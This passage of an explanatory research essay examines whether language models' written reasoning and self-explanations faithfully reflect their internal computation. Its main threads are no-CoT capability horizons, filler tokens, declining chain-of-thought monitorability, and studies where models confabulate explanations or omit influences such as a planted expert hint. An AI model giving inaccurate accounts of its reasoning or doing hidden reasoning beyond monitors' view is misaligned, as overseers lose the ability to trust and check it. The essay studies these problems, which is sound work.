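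Bürger and colleagues think that "necessary or not" is also too coarse for cases like their medical diagnosis. They propose four levels, which depend on the factor that an observer wants to know about, in this case the patient's age:

- *Level 0*: the model could reach the diagnosis without writing, so the text may be a rationalisation.
- *Level 1*: the model has to write to reach the diagnosis, but it can take account of age separately, in a single pass.
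- *Level 2*: age can't act separately from the necessary reasoning. It might, for instance, tilt many of the written steps slightly.
- *Level 3.m*: taking account of age requires at least *m* forward passes in a row that are devoted mainly to it.

The strong claim that deliberation makes reports faithful depends on Level 1 being sufficient. The serial-depth argument supports something closer to Level 3.m, and even at that level it doesn't guarantee that the model will write its reasoning clearly, since it might write about something else during its forward passes.

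Experimenters can't easily tell from ordinary tests which level they are studying. A model that guesses among four options is right about a quarter of the time, so multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and GPQA will seldom meet the 1% standard that Bürger and colleagues set for a necessary chain of thought. Bürger and colleagues looked for difficult problems with many possible answers, on which writing out the reasoning made a large difference.

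### Text as working memory

In the box example, the chain of thought works much like human working memory. The model has to store 43 until the next pass uses it, as a person multiplying 17 by 45 has to keep 315 in mind. The chain of thought doesn't record how the model got from box 7 to box 43, just as the person can't say how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. People hold only a few items in mind and soon lose them, but a model can reread exactly what it wrote thousands of tokens ago. Forgetting is much less of a problem when a model summarises its chain of thought than when a person describes how they solved a long puzzle. The model also keeps the internal results of earlier passes, which its higher layers can use without any of this appearing in words. These results contain far more than the text does. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries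 at most about 17 bits, whereas each layer represents that token with thousands of numbers.

A person who thinks aloud has a thought and then describes it, sometimes badly. When a model uses a number it has written, the number is both the stored result and the report of it, so there is no separate description to get wrong. This is the best reason to expect written steps to be faithful, but it applies only to text the model goes on to use. A chain of thought also contains remarks that resemble a person's commentary, such as "this seems the most natural approach", and a model can write these without storing anything in them that later passes need.

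### Which tasks gained from writing in 2024

For a while, researchers could say fairly simply that written reasoning helped mainly with symbolic tasks, mathematics and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. In the reviewed papers, writing out the reasoning first raised average accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as manipulating strings of letters), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The same pattern appeared within MMLU, where as much as 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

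They also compared drawing up a formal plan for a solution with carrying it out. Much of the benefit came from working through the calculations or logical steps. This fits the serial-depth argument, since each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before.

A small gain from written reasoning doesn't prove that a task is easy enough for one pass, because the model may lack the facts it needs. Averages can also hide a few questions on which writing was essential. Still, the study shows roughly where the boundary lay in 2024. Models could generally answer questions about history or common sense just as well at once, so the reasoning they wrote on such questions mostly reflected a tendency to write it rather than a need. On mathematics and logic, they often needed to write out their reasoning.

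### Measuring what models can do without writing

Since then, the range of tasks a model can do in one pass has grown considerably. In the post on GPT-6 Astra, the model scored 97% without written reasoning on GSM1K, a set of grade-school math problems in the style of GSM8K. Under the same condition, it scored 89% on the hardest part of GPQA and 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The experimenters told the model to answer from recall and chose a low setting for reasoning effort. In their follow-up runs, they confirmed that it had used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 answers.

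To compare results on such different tests, researchers estimate a *no-CoT time horizon*. They first estimate how long each problem takes a skilled person. They then make the model answer immediately, correct its score for lucky guesses and fit a curve that relates its success to the time people need. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. If *h* is the horizon, the curve gives the chance of success on a problem that takes a person time *t* as

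P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*s*),

where *s* determines how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half whatever the value of *s*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without written working. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models in the test solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

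The LessWrong estimate for Astra is less precise. It drew on 31 tests with very short answers. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so there were too few problems hard enough to show where it begins to fail. The first fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes, but with *s* at only 0.276 the curve was almost flat. It implied that, without writing anything, Astra could solve 37% of problems that take a person 16 hours. The experimenters found this implausible. They added ten imaginary tests with problems of between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got a horizon of about 19 minutes. When they instead left out the tests on which Astra's performance didn't vary, they got about 9 minutes. In the end they judged that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

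A reader of the post objected to the imaginary failures. Nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on two-hour problems, and the real data suggest it might do quite well on some. The reader preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would be above 8 minutes. That conclusion seems safer because the lower end of the range rests more on real results, while the upper end depends heavily on the experimenters' assumptions.

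Horizons also differ greatly between tasks, which a single figure doesn't show. The table gives some of Astra's results, with the median horizon estimate and 95% confidence interval for each task.

| Task | Accuracy without writing | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 15% | 15 seconds | 7–25 seconds |
| Tower of London (planning moves between pegs) | 70% | 17 seconds | 14–23 seconds |
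| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes | 50 seconds–2.1 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes | 1.3–1.7 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual patterns) | 55% | 5.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes–1.6 hours |
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 24 minutes | 17–41 minutes |

The estimate for competition mathematics is close to what AISI reportedly found with similar material, but the horizon for planning moves in the Tower of London puzzle is about eighty times shorter. The shortest horizons in the table are for puzzles that require looking several moves ahead or trying possibilities and backtracking. This work is hard to do in parallel, so by the serial-depth argument, models should still need to write it out. A mathematics problem may take a student 24 minutes for other reasons, such as having to search for a theorem that a model recalls immediately. A time horizon therefore measures how impressive a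 model's unwritten work is by human standards, not how many serial steps it involves.

A horizon is the problem length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. With the imaginary tests included, Astra's curve falls to 80% success at about a minute and a half. So Astra solves perhaps half of the 20-minute problems without writing, but it would still need to write to be reliable on much shorter ones. Whether a task is deliberative for a given model can therefore vary from one problem to the next, even within a single test.

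### Filler tokens

Models that answer without written reasoning can also do better when the prompt contains more text, even if that text adds no information. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made models answer competition problems immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 45% of them. When Greenblatt added *filler tokens* (numbers counting up from 1), the figure rose to about 51%. Repeating the problem several times had much the same effect. Earlier experiments had found no such benefit in older models.

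Filler tokens had a larger effect on Astra. Ten of them raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.1 percentage points, 100 raised it by 9.5, and 500 raised it by 12.4. A thousand did no better than 500. The benefit was small or absent on several other tests, including some where Astra was already nearly perfect. On a test of strategic reasoning with numerical answers, ten filler tokens lowered the score by 14 points.

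In a standard transformer, filler such as "1, 2, 3" can't lengthen the chain of serial steps. The experimenter chose the numbers in advance, so they can't carry a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. But the network processes every token in the prompt, and it can use the filler positions to work on different parts of the problem at once. Filler should therefore help when a problem has parts that the network can handle in parallel, and it shouldn't help with a single long chain such as the thirty slips.

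This matters for faithfulness because a reader who saw only the count from 1 to 500 couldn't tell that the network had used it to solve a geometry problem. Ordinary reasoning could partly serve the same purpose. A paragraph of sensible-looking working might improve an answer through its content, the extra computation it allows, or both. If the score falls when the paragraph is removed, an experimenter can't tell which was responsible, so researchers often replace the reasoning with filler of the same length as a check.

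### Why the boundary moves

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied models at several stages of development. They found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the *base model*, the network trained to predict text but not yet trained further, has a lower *perplexity*, meaning that it predicts text better. Some architectural changes also helped.

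Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and developers have worked for years to reduce it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more reasoning without writing it out, and argued that lowering perplexity consistently leads to this.

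This is plausible even if a network gets no deeper. Published solutions often skip steps, so a model that predicts the next line well has to do some of the missing work internally. It may also have learned to recall results that a weaker model has to derive. Ericsson and Simon described something similar in people, who stop being aware of intermediate steps with practice. Redwood Research found that openly available models have hardly become deeper in recent years, so extra layers probably explain little of their improvement. But perplexity tends to fall as developers use larger networks and more data, and a correlation alone doesn't show which of these changes matters.

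Changing the architecture can move the boundary more abruptly. A *looped transformer* runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. If the network in the box example ran its layers three times per token, it could follow 36 links in one pass and would not have to write down any of the 30. Media reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra has this kind of design, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). Redwood Research considers the cause of the change in Astra unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

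Other designs would remove the need for text almost entirely. In *latent reasoning*, a model feeds its internal state from one step directly into the next instead of turning it into a word. Redwood Research calculates depth in this case by multiplying the depth of one pass by the number of steps, so the network with a depth of 5,160 would reach about 5.2 million after a thousand steps. No openly available model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. A latent reasoning model could follow all thirty slips, and thousands more, without writing down any box numbers.

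## How accurately models explain answers given without written reasoning

As models learn to do more in a single pass, they give more answers without written reasoning, so any explanation has to come afterwards. In a summary of their research, Mayne, Kang and colleagues accept that explanations seem more faithful when the answer depends on them, but they expect fewer answers to depend on explanations as models improve. They therefore think researchers should measure how well an explanation describes an answer even when the explanation played no part in producing it.

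### What an explanation can draw on

Suppose a user asks a model for 36 + 59, the model answers 95, and the user then asks how it got that. To reply, the model runs new forward passes over a text that contains the question, the 95 and the new request, none of which shows how it reached 95.

The model's training data contains many explanations of addition, so it can write a typical one without using anything from the original computation. But it could also use that computation, since later passes can read the stored results of earlier ones. Or it might have learned in training how it tends to do such sums.

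Ordinary training does little to make a model's explanation of an answer depend on the computation that produced it. A model learns to add because adding helps it produce right answers, but it learns to explain addition largely from text in which people explain how they add. The schoolbook explanation does equally well in training whichever method the network uses. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes that a self-report should count as introspection only if the state it describes helped to cause it. An imitated explanation would fail this test even if it were true.

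### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers compared an explanation of this sort from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, with what the network had done. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers used the method described in *Circuit Tracing*. It trains a *replacement model* to imitate parts of the network with components that are easier to interpret. Each of these components, or *features*, usually responds to something people can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, an *attribution graph* shows which features contributed to which others and to the answer. To find out what the arithmetic features responded to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

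The graph for 36 + 59 had two main paths. In the first, features for the rough size of the numbers led to a feature for adding numbers near 36 and 60, and then to one for a sum near 92. In the second, features for the last digits led to a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, and then to one for a sum ending in 5. The network combined the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

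The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in conversation, and afterwards how it had got the answer. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same features as before.

Claude's explanation was partly right. The network did combine the 6 and the 9, apparently from memory. But it found the tens digit by estimating the whole sum, whereas Claude said it had carried the 1 and then added the tens column.

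An attribution graph is only a hypothesis about the network, so the researchers also changed some features to see the effect. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that such features control the last digit, although it comes from a different task.

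The replacement model only approximates the network, and the graphs don't show why the network attended to one part of the text rather than another. The researchers also traced only the answer, so the trace shows that Claude's explanation was partly wrong but not how Claude came up with it.

### Other models and other questions

Other models may add differently. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that they add by combining two of these representations into a third. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for separate digit positions. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), some recent work suggests that models rely on many small rules of thumb instead of a single algorithm. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, looked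 for a variable that records the carried 1 in two-digit sums and concluded that the models it examined may not have one.

These papers measured how models add, not how they say they add. Still, they suggest that if two models gave the same schoolbook explanation, it could be nearly right for one and mostly wrong for the other. The explanation would be more accurate for a model that handles each digit position separately than it was for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

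*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) compared the steps in a model's explanations with its internal steps, using factual questions that take two steps to answer, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model answered first and then explained its answer. If it explained that Ingmar Bergman directed the film and was Swedish, the researchers checked whether they could decode "Ingmar Bergman" from the model's internal states as it processed the question.

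When the answer was correct, the person or thing named in the explanation matched an internal state 48% of the time for the smallest of four models and 69% for the largest. But the match is an imperfect measure of the explanation's accuracy. The network may represent Bergman without using that representation to answer, or it may use him in a form that the decoder doesn't detect. It may also have learned to associate *Persona* with Sweden directly, in which case an explanation that mentions Bergman would be true of the film but not of how the model answered.

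These questions require two serial steps. If the models took those steps, they did so inside the network. So even when a task needs serial steps, a model that never writes them down doesn't reliably explain its answer accurately afterwards.

### Looking for a link inside the network

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether models' explanations use the computation that produced the answer at all. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard began with a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three small models between 64 and 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When they explained their answers without reasoning first, two credited the expert less than 2% of the time and the third 6.4% of the time.

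The omission alone doesn't show that the explanations ignored the expert, because a model might use the expert's opinion to write an explanation but not mention it. Eftekharizadeh therefore copied internal states from the pass that chose the answer into the pass that began the explanation. This shifted the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the paper's scale. But states from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted them by 0.189, so almost none of the effect depended on which option the expert had named.

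In another test, Eftekharizadeh located the direction in the network's internal states that encoded the expert's choice, and edited the states along it. This affected the explanation in one model, but editing along a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect. A fourth model passed one version of the test, but that result is hard to interpret because the real and scrambled edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these experiments have not established a link, though the models may have one that the tests missed.

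Training can strengthen the link between a model's explanations and its behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to a question would change if a hint in the question were removed. A second training objective limited changes to the model's behaviour, but it still changed slightly. Where the old and new behaviour led to different explanations, the trained model described its new behaviour 79% of the time, even though all its training examples described the old behaviour.

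Guo and colleagues also copied internal states between prompts. When this shifted the answer, it usually shifted the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the second objective. This is better evidence that the answer and explanation share a computation than accuracy alone, since a model can be accurate by guessing well. But the model had learned to report only whether and how its answer would change, not how it weighed the hint.

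### Checking explanations against behaviour

Most studies test models' explanations without looking inside the network. An early example is *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which used a self-consistency test. If a model says that certain words made it call a film review positive, it shouldn't be able to reach the same verdict without those words. The paper tested three kinds of explanation, in which the model listed the important words, blanked them out, or rewrote the review so that its own verdict would change.

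The most accurate kind of explanation differed among the three models, all now old. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, Llama 2 explained itself most accurately by rewriting the text, Mistral by listing important words, and Falcon 40B by blanking words out. Results also varied between tasks, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

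Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, repeated the rewriting test with ten newer models. With each doubling in model size, the share of rewritten texts that changed the model's verdict rose by about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are better at identifying what their decisions depend on. But changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" would change almost any reader's verdict on whether a film review is positive, so a model could pass the test from general knowledge of reviews, without knowing anything particular about itself.

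They also found that explanations can become more convincing while becoming less faithful. When they made the models identify the important words before rewriting, the edits more closely matched what people considered important but changed the model's own verdict less often.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, looked for unexpected influences by inserting single words into texts and checking whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one case, a model judged whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. Adding "greyish" to the description of a building changed its answer from almost certainly "undecided" to 94% "yes". The model explained that the man was sweeping the ground, and didn't mention "greyish".

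A model could mention every word that changed its answer by repeating the whole text in its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured whether explanations mentioned words more often when those words changed the answer. Across 75 models, larger and more capable ones did better.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one of their seven datasets, a model is given a short description of an employee, predicts whether she will leave her job soon, and explains its answer. The two cases in a pair usually differ in one or two details, such as how long the employee has worked there.

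Five models then act as predictors. Each reads the first case, the tested model's answer to it and the second case, and predicts how the tested model will answer the second. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ is their accuracy with them, the *normalised simulatability gain* is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

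The gain is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 9.55 of a possible 27.5 points, or a gain of 34.7%. A gain of 100% would mean that predictors with explanations were always right, and a negative gain would mean that explanations made them less accurate.

The gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Very small models did worst, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. Gains varied more with the type of case, averaging 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. No model could have reached 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same case. For Qwen3-32B, which gained 35.6%, the researchers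 estimated a maximum of about 78%.

The predictors overestimated how often the tested model would change its answer, and some of the gain came from correcting this bias. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% with one. An explanation might reduce these errors simply by making the first answer sound firm, whether or not it gave the model's real reasons.

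To test this possibility, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This test is much like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of people's reports with observers' guesses. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
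|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers than another model's explanations. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior position, given her age and education. In a second case, where she had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five predictors got both models' second answers right when they read each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

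Explanations from another model that had given the same answer provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the original model explaining itself. The researchers take the remaining difference as evidence of privileged access, but it doesn't have to come from observing the original computation. As they say in their summary, a model may have learned about its own tendencies in training. The same caution applies to models' reports of how they weigh evidence. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), these reports concern stable traits, not the computation in a particular forward pass.

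In the ten models with reported figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. The researchers call these cases "egregious" in their summary and "highly misleading" in their paper. In one, a car could drive on into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing the road. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to drive on, explaining that a car should avoid actively swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve.

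The percentages are an imperfect count of false explanations because they include any case in which all five predictors would have been wrong anyway, and some in which the model might have answered differently on another run. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were more likely to make an explanation misleading than changes in race, sex or age, so the percentages do not mainly reflect hidden prejudice.

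### Answers given with and without reasoning

The range of 11% to 37% includes answers given after reasoning, since most of the models reasoned before they responded. The researchers also randomly varied whether a model had to answer before or after explaining, but they didn't report results separately for the two orders. When the explanation came first, it could influence the answer, so it was a chain of thought rather than an after-the-fact explanation.

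Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gain of 33.9% with reasoning switched off and 39.8% at the highest reasoning setting. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 31.6% and 36.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even with reasoning off, each model's own explanations were more useful than the other model's. One of the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before responding, had the highest gain in the main comparison of 18 models. In the Qwen 3 family, the explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the chain of thought did, perhaps because it named the important factors directly.

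These results show that explanations can be informative even when a model hasn't reasoned first. They are weaker evidence that models can look back at their internal computation, because even with reasoning off, a model that explained first could have based its answer on the explanation. The same problem applies to the researchers' argument that Gemma's advantage is a sign of introspection.

The comparison also can't show whether explanations are more faithful when a task requires deliberation, because these tasks apparently didn't. Across the six datasets with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right 66.5% of the time with reasoning off and 67.0% at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate with more reasoning. Since the models did about as well without reasoning, the experiment only tests the effect of reasoning on tasks that don't require it, where it seems to improve the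 explanation slightly at best.

### Invented or incomplete

This evidence could mean that models *confabulate*, inventing plausible explanations without intending to deceive, or that their explanations are incomplete but still informative. Both can be true of the same explanation. Nisbett and Wilson's readers correctly identified what had affected their ratings of an applicant's intelligence, but they may have inferred it from common beliefs. Similarly, a model that cites high blood sugar to explain a diagnosis may be right about what affected its answer but have inferred it from common beliefs.

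Confabulation is the better description of Claude's claim that it carried the 1, and probably of the explanations that didn't mention the expert. When asked about its method, Claude described the one that people learn at school. In the other case, the models left out an influence that people seldom give as a reason. Both times, the models had a ready-made explanation that sounded better than the true one.

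The second reading fits better when a model's explanation is about which of several obvious facts mattered to its decision. In these cases the usual reasons are often the real ones, and models' explanations of their own decisions seem to be slightly more accurate than another model's guesses. So a bank that asks a model why it rejected a loan may learn something about how the model treats income or debt, but probably much less about whether a colleague's opinion in the file swayed it.

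## Whether models can report internal states they never wrote down

Suppose a model chooses between two flats and names its choice immediately. Ceiling height may have counted twice as much as floor area, but that ratio never appeared in any text. If models can report only what they have written down, they should be able to state such weights only by guessing what most buyers want. Researchers can test this by giving a model preferences that nobody could guess, or by altering its internal states and asking whether it notices anything.

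### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave random preferences to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They made up 100 characters, each of whom chose between products of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a flat. The options always differed in the same five attributes, and for each character the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character preferred whichever option had the higher value of

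*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of an attribute and *a*ᵢ is the option's score on it. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, which means training them further, on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data.

The models learned to choose as the characters would. The weights estimated from their new choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as Macbeth and to report only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because these conversations didn't include them.

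Next, the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on choices by 100 new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy. For these, the models had only their existing assumptions about what each character prefers. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used.

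| Choices | Training in reporting | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned preferences | None | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned preferences | On other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained choices | None | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained choices | On the original characters | 0.71 | 0.70 |

When the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, reported weights for the same characters, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. So the fine-tuned models' reports drew on information about their new preferences that they had never put into words. After training, their reports were nearly as accurate as those of the people who chose between rental homes, whose average correlation was about 0.80.

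The result for untrained choices is harder to interpret. If a model assumes that Jean Valjean wants cheap cereal, that assumption can guide both its choice and its report, and an outsider might well assume the same. Training may have helped partly by teaching the models to express such assumptions as numbers.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. The models might have learned to describe Macbeth's preferences while learning to choose as Macbeth.

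Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore looked for a link between choices and reports inside the network. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of several sizes, without training them to report their preferences. Every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report its new preferences accurately, and it did so late in training. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can evidently act on a preference for some time before it can report it.

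The two versions of the model also stored the preferences in different layers. The researchers removed the effects of fine-tuning one layer at a time and found that the version with accurate reports relied on layers five or six places earlier. They suggest that the parts of the network that put preferences into words can use only information available early enough. A test on a 14-billion-parameter model supported this. The model reported poorly when the researchers fine-tuned all 40 layers, but markedly better when they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20.

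They then measured how much each part of the fine-tuning contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 models with inaccurate reports, where 1 would mean identical patterns and 0 unrelated ones. This is good evidence that accurate reports draw on some of the same stored information as the choices, but it doesn't show that the model observes itself choosing. A network that stores Macbeth's taste for high ceilings in one place can use that information to pick a flat in one conversation and to describe the taste in another.

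### Predicting one's own answers

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the answer's second character. They also trained a second model on the same data about the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while the second model predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. If that data were the only useful source of information, the two should have predicted equally well.

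The models failed when they had to predict properties of longer answers. Binder and colleagues explain both results by *self-simulation*, in which the model works out its answer internally and then extracts the property. If a model is asked what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to name a fruit, it can choose "mango" in its lower layers and find the "a" in higher ones, all in one forward pass. To predict whether a 500-word story it wrote would end happily, the model would have to compose the story first, without being able to write down the words that each later sentence depends on.

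This limit made the model in the box example write down "43", and here it makes self-reports worse as tasks become more deliberative. Writing out the story would solve the problem, but then anyone could read the ending, and the model would have no privileged access to it. Deliberation can therefore help a model report the steps it has written while making it harder for the model to predict what it will do.

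The models also had no advantage in predicting their own *sycophancy*, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion. A model's sycophancy is more useful to know about than the second letter of its answer.

Later comparisons of the same kind disagree. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Each model learned to judge claims about itself and about the other, and neither had an advantage in judging claims about itself. But Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for models' own explanations, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models could learn to explain their own internal features better than other models could, even when the other models were more capable. That paper also found that the more a model resembled the one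 it was explaining, the better its explanations were.

That correlation suggests another interpretation, because every model resembles itself perfectly. A model might predict itself well for the same reason that it would predict a near-copy well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to separate resemblance from self-access. They gave 21 openly available models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, so that only one was grammatical. For each pair, they calculated

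Δ = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂),

where *P*(*S*) is the probability that the model gives to a sentence. A positive Δ means that the model finds the first sentence likelier. They then asked the model which sentence was better English.

A model's answers did not match its own Δ more closely than that of a near-copy, such as a model that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. They should have if the model could consult its own probabilities. How closely one model's answers matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the models were, and the match was no closer than similarity predicted when the two were the same model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result. Models were fairly accurate whether the researchers used their probabilities or their answers, but the two methods often disagreed about particular pairs.

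These probabilities are a clear example of something a model computes automatically and never writes down, so the result fits the prediction. However, the researchers asked about English, not about the model. A model could answer properly from what it has read about grammar without consulting its own probabilities, even if it could consult them. The models also had no training in reporting, and such training made a large difference to reports of choice weights.

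### Inferring a state from the text

A model may describe itself correctly because it can read the evidence in its context, but it may also imitate how people describe themselves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan discuss a case in which Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no means of doing so, and they conclude that it was imitating the way people describe writing.

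The other report was about *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token and isn't part of the network's input. Gemini was asked to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love hidden in scents and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They count a report as introspective if it is accurate and caused by the state it describes, even if the cause works through text the model has written.

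Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this makes introspection too easy. Suppose someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but only by reading an instrument that anyone could read.

Researchers repeated the temperature test with four newer models and varied the kind of sentence they requested. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and generally no better than chance. The researchers propose counting a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation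 or less.

A causal link is enough to show that a report isn't pure imitation. But a user who wants to learn something that isn't already in the text needs reports that meet the stricter definition, and the temperature reports don't.

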